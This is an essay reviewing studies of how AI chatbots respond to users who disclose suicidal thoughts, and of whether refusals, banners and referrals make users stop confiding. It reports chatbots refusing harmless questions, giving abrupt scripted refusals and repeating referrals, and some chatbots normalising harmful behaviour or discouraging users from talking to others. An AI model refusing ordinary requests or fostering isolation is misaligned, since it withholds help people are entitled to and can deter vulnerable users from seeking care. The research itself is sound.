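The clearest account of deterrence comes from A.D., a 25-year-old man and one of 19 people whom Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed for *It happened to be the perfect thing*. A chatbot had flagged one of his messages, and he couldn't tell why. "So you avoid those things, or at least I do," he said. He added that a conversation that goes wrong almost hurts more than it helps. He kept using chatbots but started to censor himself.

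His account follows the sequence that worries critics of risk flags: his message was flagged, the judgement wasn't explained, and he changed what he was willing to write. But the paper doesn't say what the message was about or what he left out afterwards. Not knowing what had caused the flag may have made the effect worse, as it might for users of ChatGPT Health, whose banner appears erratically.

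Most of the 19 participants in a study by Siddals and colleagues said that safety measures had disrupted conversations they otherwise found comforting. Li, who was 18, described showing strong emotion and being turned away, which felt like losing "your last chance to talk to people". Such rejections were the closest participants came to describing harm, according to the study.

Anna, who was 24, told a chatbot she was depressed, and it told her to speak to a professional. She replied that she had already called a local crisis line and it hadn't helped. The chatbot said it was only an AI and not as good as a living person. Anna insisted it was better because it was listening, and they kept repeating the argument. She was upset, but she disclosed more than before to get past the referral.

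Ajmani and colleagues report that one respondent grew more and more frustrated because a chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline. The respondent never called, and went to sleep after the conversation. None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, not even those whom a chatbot had repeatedly referred to one. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only four had turned to AI with active suicidal thoughts, so many may have felt that a crisis line wasn't meant for them.

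A chatbot that misunderstands a harmless remark can make the user feel watched. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him more tired than when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He said that after a response like this "you're not sure what they're gonna use the information for". Nobody had told him that anyone would read the conversation, but he inferred a loss of privacy from the chatbot's change in manner.

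He also found the advice patronising because he already knew that doctors existed. Another user avoided the 988 lifeline because it had once checked her location, and she feared that calling could bring the police to her home.

The same woman had felt ashamed when a chatbot first told her that a subject was inappropriate. Yet she preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because at least she knew that something she wrote had triggered the system. When the chatbot gently changed the subject, she could no longer tell whether she was hearing the voice she trusted or a safety script. Users may therefore find visible signals easier to live with than hidden ones, but they can also learn from visible signals what to leave out.

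A third user left ChatGPT after several refusals and took the same concerns to Gemini. In ChatGPT's logs, she would have appeared to stop disclosing them. A chatbot that deters its users might therefore have little effect on how much they disclose overall, if another chatbot responds to them better. Switching is easy as long as chatbots' responses to a declined referral vary as much as they did in the audit.

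One of the professionals described a much more severe reaction from some clients when she has to act on their suicidal intent. They are so upset that they say they will never tell her anything again, in case she calls the police. She said she can often repair the relationship over time, but doubted that a chatbot could. However, her clients were reacting to an actual intervention rather than an on-screen message, as most of the chatbot users were.

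### Users who were glad of the referral

Some people resent a referral at first but later approve of it. One man told Tang and colleagues that when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, he felt angry and sad, as if he were losing a friend. He later thought it "did the right thing" by telling him to seek help, and he wished he had listened sooner. He recognised that the advice was easier for him to follow because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

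A survey by Tang and colleagues supports this. They showed participants examples of refusals, mostly from news stories and Reddit posts by unhappy users, and asked them to rate the likely effect of each on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, where 4 is neutral. Ratings averaged 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. Participants therefore expected the harm to fade, even though most of the examples were refusals that had gone badly. Professionals rated refusals slightly higher than users did (4.07 versus 3.64).

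A chatbot can also refer users to a therapist they already have. Siddals and colleagues interviewed a 44-year-old American who described the chatbot Pi and a human therapist as agreeing with each other. When "things got too dark", Pi would encourage this person to talk to the therapist, whom they already trusted. Pi remained available afterwards. A 60-year-old man said that using a chatbot had helped him seek therapy and feel more comfortable speaking to a therapist.

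Some users want more escalation than chatbots provide. In the Reddit posts that Varadarajan and colleagues studied, one person wondered whether saying something direct enough to set off all the safety protocols would bring in a human, and asked whether they could reach someone by phone without going that far. The prospect of a human response gave this user a reason to say more, which is the opposite of deterrence. It might also lead someone to exaggerate, making the disclosure less accurate.

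Users seem to want chatbots to notice danger. Participants in the survey rated the importance of noticing a crisis at 4.16 out of 5, slightly above emotional warmth at 3.99. They rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest, at 4.46, followed by openness about the limits of privacy, at 4.34. People who want to know the limits of privacy may still say less once they hear them, as the soldiers did, but few would want a company to hide them.

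Many of the people whose testimonies Ajmani and colleagues collected went on from a chatbot to other help. Of the 53 respondents, 20% sought professional care after the conversation, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping strategy the chatbot had suggested. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to call their regular therapist in the morning. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have sought help anyway. But the respondents who rejected helplines were not rejecting all human help.

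Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians. The experts mostly wanted chatbots to lead people towards that kind of contact. One, who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, thought human connection was worth more because it was harder than turning to ChatGPT. Another pointed out that crises can happen outside a therapist's office hours. The two views are compatible if a chatbot can help during those hours without giving people a reason to skip therapy appointments.

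### What someone who stops talking would lose

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants said that AI was their only source of mental health support. Of these, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the other participants. If a notice deterred someone in this group from disclosing, they might have nobody else to tell, which is the outcome Freedenthal fears.

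Three-quarters of participants found the conversations helpful often or very often, and of the 107 who considered it very important that AI helped them stay safe from suicidal or self-harming urges, 65 said it did so often or almost every time. Yet 54.0% of participants, and 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts, had at least once had a chatbot normalise a harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief. People with active suicidal thoughts therefore seem to have the most to lose if they stop disclosing to chatbots, but stopping might also spare them some of these harms.

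Those figures don't show that chatbots cause the harm, because people who are very unwell may steer conversations in darker directions or interpret replies differently. The figures also rely on people's memories of a whole year and cover many different chatbots. Someone may remember one infuriating refusal and forget ten banners she dismissed. Siddals and colleagues conducted their interviews in early 2024, when most of the participants used Pi. Pi and the chatbots that replaced it have changed a great deal since then.

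### The people these studies could not reach

None of these studies can establish what share of users hold back. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed by Tang and colleagues had met a refusal, and researchers choose which interview quotations to publish based on what they illustrate. People with a grievance may also be quicker to volunteer. One researcher conducted and coded all 19 interviews for Siddals and colleagues, and his own good experiences of using and developing such chatbots may have made him more sympathetic to complaints about interruptions.

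A more serious problem is that every user in these samples had already turned to AI for support. Varadarajan and colleagues included only people who had done so in the past year, which excludes anyone who read about human reviewers and decided never to confide in a chatbot. Siddals and colleagues required at least three separate conversations about mental health, each lasting 20 minutes or more. Someone who saw a banner in their first conversation and never tried again would not have qualified.

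## How should an assistant signal concern?

Companies must decide how a chatbot should respond before they have better evidence, because people already tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts every day. The main options lead to quite different replies to the same person, such as the student in the invented case, who tells a chatbot late at night that she sometimes wishes she would not wake up.

### Six replies to one disclosure

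The table's last column grades the support for each reply. "Trial" means researchers randomly assigned people to something close to that reply. "Survey" means people said they preferred it, "analogy" means the evidence comes from another setting, and "opinion" means there is only an argument. None of these trials measured what people went on to tell a general-purpose chatbot.

| Option | What the student sees | Support |
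|---|---|---|
| Banner alone | A box above the chat: "Help is available. Call or text 988." | Analogy |
| Referral and stop | "I can't talk about this. Please contact 988 or a mental health professional." | Opinion |
| Acknowledgement, then resources | "That sounds very painful, and I'm glad you told me. If you'd like to talk to a person tonight, you can call or text 988." | Survey |
| Direct question about safety | "When you wish you wouldn't wake up, do you also think about killing yourself?" | Trial (that asking is safe), analogy (that it helps) |
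| Question about what makes help hard | "Lots of people don't want to call a helpline. What would make it hard for you?" | Trial, with mixed results |
| Statement of who can see the chat | "The company stores this chat, and staff may read it if software detects serious danger." | Analogy |

A banner alone is most like the helpline notice on a search engine, which did no detectable harm and little good. But the student is writing to a chatbot, which, unlike a search engine, can reply to her. If the banner appears and the text below it continues discussing her essay, she learns that software flagged what she wrote, but she still gets no response to it.

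The best argument for having a chatbot give a referral and end the discussion is that it then can't say anything dangerous about the subject. Safeguards do tend to weaken over long conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged this. But the argument considers only the chatbot's worst replies and ignores what users do after it turns them away. In interviews, users described being turned away as the most hurtful part.

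Acknowledging what the user said before giving a helpline number takes one sentence. People surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked this reply first, although they were judging a reply to someone else.

The direct question is the only option that lets the chatbot learn how much danger she is in. Her wish not to wake up may come from exhaustion, or she may also have a plan. Given the trial in New York schools, the question is unlikely to do harm, but she may not answer honestly if she thinks a yes will set off an alert.

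Asking people what makes it hard to get help has the most direct evidence, but the two main trials had conflicting results. Koko's menu of reasons increased the reported use of crisis services, while the Dutch helpline's tailored message did not lead more people to the helpline. Both offered a fixed list of reasons, so neither tested an open question like the one in the table. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tool with if-then rules, built for people whose suicidal thoughts researchers were already monitoring. It was a development and usability study, so it can't resolve the conflict between the trials.

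A statement about who can see the chat has to be true for the particular product and user, including any trusted contact the user has named. It should probably be short, since a long leaflet made German voters suspicious. Deciding when to show it is harder, because a statement that appears only after a user mentions not waking up becomes a risk flag. A company could avoid this by showing everyone the same sentence when they first open the app and having the chatbot repeat it to anyone who asks.

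A chatbot could combine most of these replies. It could acknowledge what the student said, ask about suicide, and mention the number once. If she declines to call, it could then ask what would make calling hard. Nobody has tested that sequence as a whole, and a first message that contained all of it might look like a form.

### Ask, persuade, refer

Gatekeeper training teaches ordinary people how to respond to someone who may be suicidal. In the Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) programme, they learn to bring up suicide openly, encourage the person to accept help, and refer them to someone who can provide it. Before Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop on suicide prevention, someone Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots could be a kind of gatekeeper, directing people to emergency care without trying to provide it.

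Nepal and colleagues see gatekeeper training as a possible model for what a chatbot should do after someone declines a referral. In that training, persuasion is largely a matter of finding out what stands in the way and working on it. If a student says she won't call because her flatmates would hear, a gatekeeper might suggest texting. The chatbots in the audit mostly repeated the referral or dropped it. Even GLM 5.3, which asked about obstacles most often, did so in only 12.2% of its replies after a refusal.

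The training may not transfer well to chatbots. A teacher who has learned QPR can sit with a student, make the call with her and ask how she is the next day. A chatbot can do little but talk, so it can easily end up repeating itself when it tries to persuade. Anna's chatbot kept recommending professionals after she had explained that a crisis line hadn't helped. The evidence on persuasion is also discouraging. Nepal and colleagues cite a review in which efforts to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. They also cite a randomised trial of gatekeeper training, but it examined the impact on secondary school staff, which doesn't show that the people they approach get help.

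A second attempt may also persuade someone who has a good reason to refuse. The survey participant who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease understood what a hospital stay would involve. The model therefore supports a second attempt mainly when the chatbot has learned something from the first. Repeating the same phone number to the student gives her no new reason to call and may teach her that objecting is pointless.

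### Does an abrupt refusal do harm of its own?

Ni and Yang think that a chatbot's abrupt refusal can add psychological harm to whatever the person was already suffering. In their December 2025 proposal, they call this Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm. They draw on therapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment and is unethical. Someone who has confided in a warm chatbot may feel similarly rejected when it switches to a script, and may then avoid asking anyone for help.

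The proposed Compassionate Completion Standard turns a refusal into a gradual transition. Before any crisis, the chatbot explains that it has safety rules. If a risk appears, it slows down, acknowledges the person's feelings and says in plain language that a rule may limit the subject. It then offers two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to someone they trust or planning a call to a helpline, and asks what might make reaching out easier. It takes responsibility for the limit with a line such as "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." Finally, it checks that the person agrees with the plan and tells them they can come back.

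Ni and Yang make clear that their proposal is conceptual. Their main case is one anonymised post on the Chinese social network RedNote, from a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" before a safety warning interrupted the conversation. One of the two authors founded an organisation that works on human-AI interaction in mental health. The interviews by Siddals and colleagues make the harm plausible, but they can't separate the effects of the refusal from the distress that came before it.

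Ni and Yang themselves warn that a gentle, staged ending may prolong the kind of conversation in which safeguards weaken, because it takes longer than an abrupt one. They want randomised trials to check for this. The early explanation of safety rules could also backfire, because someone who hears it before mentioning anything sensitive may start to wonder what not to say.

Both problems arise because the chatbot is preparing to stop discussing the subject. Most current chatbots will keep talking about suicidal feelings and refuse only requests for things like instructions for self-harm. The student has asked for nothing dangerous, so it would be simpler not to refuse at all. The standard makes more sense when a chatbot has to refuse a request, since it can decline and keep talking with the person.

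### When warmth becomes a substitute for people

Nepal and colleagues quote a conversation in which Claude Opus 5 gave helpline numbers and the scripted user said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Claude replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but did not mention outside help again. A person who is afraid of being a burden might find that reply a great relief. But the reply also gives her less reason to try anyone else, and a chatbot can't guarantee it will always be there.

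In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) interviewed the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who thinks chatbots should be bridges to people and practical tools, not therapists. She wants chatbots to remind users, every time, that they are talking to a machine and that real human connection matters. She mentions that users share scripts telling a chatbot to play a therapist and never refer them to anyone, and she connects these scripts to the case of Sophie Rottenberg. Whiteside suggests the chatbot decline the role and help the user work out who in their life they could talk to.

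The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some support to this concern. People whose chatbots acted like therapists, promised confidentiality or invited them to keep talking also reported relying on AI more. These behaviours may not have caused the reliance, because people who already depend on a chatbot have more conversations and so more chances to encounter them. Only 34% of participants wanted AI to act like a therapist, although many wanted things that therapists do, such as acknowledging feelings and checking them against reality.

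Whiteside's reminder could also fail if the chatbot repeats it too often. Someone who turned to a chatbot because people judged her may hear a fifth "I'm a machine" as another way of telling her to go elsewhere. A chatbot can be warm and still encourage her to turn to other people, for instance by helping the student write two lines to her sister or practise what she would say. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest testing this kind of help, and warn that a chatbot should not assume a relationship is safe or promise how the other person will respond. For some people, practising may also feel like enough, and they will never send the message.

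### The case for a fixed referral

The advantage of a fixed, conspicuous referral is that a company can make software show the same helpline number every time a classifier detects suicidal thoughts, whatever the model writes. The need for this is smaller than Voss (2026) suggested in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, a report on DistressBench, but a failure rate closer to 2% would still matter. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, 2% of them is 24,000 people.

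Outsiders can also check a fixed referral easily. A regulator can see whether the number appeared and was right for the user's country, but would struggle to judge whether thousands of different replies were kind enough. The referral also reaches people who have never heard of the service. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people in crisis don't know helplines exist.

However, people may not use a helpline number even when it is shown reliably. Most people who turn helplines down already know about them, so showing the number mainly helps the minority who don't. A banner is also only as reliable as the classifier that triggers it, and ChatGPT Health's banner appeared erratically. A company assessed on whether the number appears has little reason to find out what happens to users afterwards.

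A chatbot can still display a crisis line number, but the number should not be the whole response or come before everything else. A small, permanent link to crisis services, visible to every user in every chat, would keep most of the advantages without singling anyone out. People might stop noticing the link, so the chatbot would still have to mention it when it matters.

### Attempts to agree on a standard

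Partnership on AI is trying to replace each company's internal approach with shared guidance. In March 2026, it held a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices for more than 50 people, including staff from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, clinicians, and people who had been suicidal or had harmed themselves. They broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own criteria. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* promises three to five consensus best practices, with detailed advice on how to implement and evaluate them.

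In their primer, Saltz and Leibowicz argue that one of the six replies, ending the conversation and displaying a crisis number, is not necessarily adequate support, because how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. They favour a "warm handoff", in which a professional personally introduces someone to the next service, and cite research in which this worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But the study's title describes a correlation from a children's clinic, where staff may have given the personal introduction to families who were already keener to get help. Workshop participants considered the warm handoff a largely unsolved problem for chatbots.

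Current guidance is not yet specific enough to determine which reply an assistant should give. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026) sorts companies' current responses into six types and lists open problems, such as what to do when users don't want to be handed off to a human. The International Association for Suicide Prevention has a taskforce developing guidance, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*.

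Lawmakers may need an answer sooner. *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026), a presentation by the law firm DLA Piper, counts at least nine US state laws on chatbots and mental health, and lists protocols based on "clinical best practices and expertise" among the newer requirements. Clinicians have plenty of advice about speaking to suicidal people, but very little of it comes from tests on chatbots.

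Agreement could also spread a mistake. If experts and companies settled on a reply that seems sensible but discourages people from disclosing, every major chatbot would use it. While companies use different replies, researchers can compare them. A standard would be safer if it required companies to test the recommended reply against an alternative and publish the result.

### How much silence would a better referral justify?

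Saltz and Leibowicz describe a model in which the path to psychiatric care is a series of filters. A person has to recognise the problem, disclose it, get a referral and then reach the service. An insistent reply might get more people from the referral to the service but stop others from disclosing.

Suppose that, among people who disclose, a quiet reply leads a share *a* to get help and an insistent reply leads a larger share *b* to get help. If the insistent reply deters a share *L* of the people who would otherwise disclose, the share of that original group who get help is *b*(1 − *L*). The insistent reply does better only if *b*(1 − *L*) > *a*, which means *L* < 1 − *a*/*b*.

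In the Koko trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues, 39.8% of the control group and 48.9% of the group that saw the menu said they had used a crisis service, among those who answered the follow-up. If these rates applied to quiet and insistent replies, the insistent reply would lose its advantage once it deterred about 19% of people from disclosing (1 − 39.8/48.9). Out of 1,000 people who would have disclosed, the quiet reply would lead 398 to help. The insistent reply would lead 489 to help if everyone still disclosed, but only 396 if 190 of them said nothing.

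Among everyone in crisis whom Koko randomised, the rates are 16.14% and 20.51% if those who didn't answer used no service. The limit is then about 21%. It barely changes because it depends on the ratio between the two rates, and counting missing answers as no use lowers both by a similar proportion.

These figures are only illustrative, because Koko's users had already disclosed and nobody measured how many disclosures either version lost. The limit is also very uncertain. A rough calculation from the second pair of rates puts it between 3% and 36%. The Dutch trial by Van der Burgt found no such gain, so no loss of disclosure would have been worth accepting there.

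The calculation changes for people who come back, because a loss too small to notice in one session could matter a great deal over several. If each insistent reply causes 5% of the remaining people to stop disclosing, about 81% are left after four such conversations, and 48.9% of those is 39.8% of the original group. The two replies would do equally well by the fifth conversation, and the quiet one would do better after that.

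It also matters who stops disclosing. Koko's results suggest that some reluctant people would accept help, since many of those who had doubted that they would use the services later said they had. Deterring such people could reduce the number who get help, which would not happen if everyone deterred would have refused it anyway.

The formula doesn't count being heard as a benefit, though it may be the main thing the student wants. If getting help is worth 1 and being heard is worth *h*, the limit becomes (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *h*). With Koko's first pair of rates and *h* at one half, the limit falls from 19% to about 9%. If talking to the chatbot does harm by keeping people from each other, *h* is negative and the limit rises, to about 23% when *h* is minus one tenth. So people who agree about deterrence may still disagree about insistent replies because they disagree about whether these conversations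 do any good.

### What a false alarm costs

A chatbot can raise a false alarm by treating a user as suicidal when they aren't, or by overestimating the danger. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 test by McBain and colleagues in which Gemini gave no direct answer when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT declined to answer directly when asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, even though a referral is meant to provide such resources. Google and OpenAI have released many newer models since then.

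In the second kind, the user has suicidal thoughts but is in no immediate danger. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a chatbot treats every sign of risk as an emergency, most of the people it alarms will not be in immediate danger. But a chatbot that relies on low risk scores will sometimes miss people who seem safe and attempt suicide soon afterwards.

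How many false alarms a company should accept depends on how they affect the people wrongly flagged. Suppose that 15 of 10,000 users have suicidal thoughts. One detector finds 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 other users, while a more sensitive one finds 14 and wrongly flags 100. The more sensitive detector finds four more suicidal users but wrongly flags 90 more people. If more than four of those 90 later become suicidal and keep quiet because of how the chatbot treated them, the company has lost more disclosures than it gained.

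The risk of losing disclosures is greatest when the alarm ends the conversation. If a chatbot refuses to help a novelist, she gets no answer and learns that the subject is off limits. If it asks her a question instead, she can explain that she is writing a book and continue. Companies that want sensitive detectors therefore have good reason to pair them with mild responses. Repeating the question with every chapter would be tiresome, so the chatbot should remember her answer for the rest of the conversation unless something new suggests danger.

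### Children and people in immediate danger

Assistants have good reason to be more insistent with children, because children often can't arrange care for themselves and adults are responsible for them. Their distress can also be indirect or build up slowly, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* points out. Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, rated the risk of chatbots for teenagers' mental health support "unacceptable". One concern was that teenagers who find a chatbot good at homework may trust it too much on other things.

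Companies and charities disagree about what a more insistent response should involve. In September 2025, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and disordered eating with teenagers and directing them to expert resources instead, according to DRG News (2025). The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls for a warm handoff to crisis services when a young person is in acute distress. It also calls for chatbots to interrupt and redirect the conversation every time someone asks about methods of self-harm, which is a narrower rule than blocking the whole subject.

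In the formula, a teenager's *b* may be higher if an adult gets involved, but *L* may be higher too, because many adolescents fear that a parent will find out. Teenagers who are blocked can also turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. It seems reasonable to encourage teenagers more strongly to involve a trusted adult, while letting them talk and have some say in which adult it is, since a parent may be the cause of the distress. This is an opinion that no trial has tested. Companies also can't identify minors reliably, so any special rule for them will affect some adults and miss some minors.

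The balance is clearer when danger is immediate. If the student writes that she intends to kill herself tonight, she has already disclosed the most important thing, and her safety now matters far more than the possibility that she will say less next month. Being heard still matters, mainly because it keeps her in the conversation while help arrives. Whiteside suggests opening with "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", offering to connect the person to 988, and sharing ways to ease her distress while she is on the line. Many crises are short, according to a letter that Whiteside's group of clinicians and researchers sent to chatbot companies, so a few safer hours can be decisive.

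A suitable reply might be: "This is urgent, and you need a person with you as well as a chatbot. Can you call 988 or wake someone in the house now? You can keep writing here while you do." The chatbot should also ask the user to move away from anything they might use to hurt themselves. In the audit, GPT-5.6 Luna gave this kind of advice in 97.3% of its replies after a refusal, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 3.8%.

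It is hard to know when danger is immediate. Partnership on AI warns that no assessment predicts suicide or self-harm well. A chatbot that becomes more forceful because of a hidden score may be wrong, and will seem arbitrary to the user. If it has asked her directly, it can respond to what she said, and she can see why its tone has changed and correct it if necessary. But this works only if she is willing to answer honestly, so a chatbot that has taught her to hide her thoughts in ordinary conversations will be least able to help her in an emergency.
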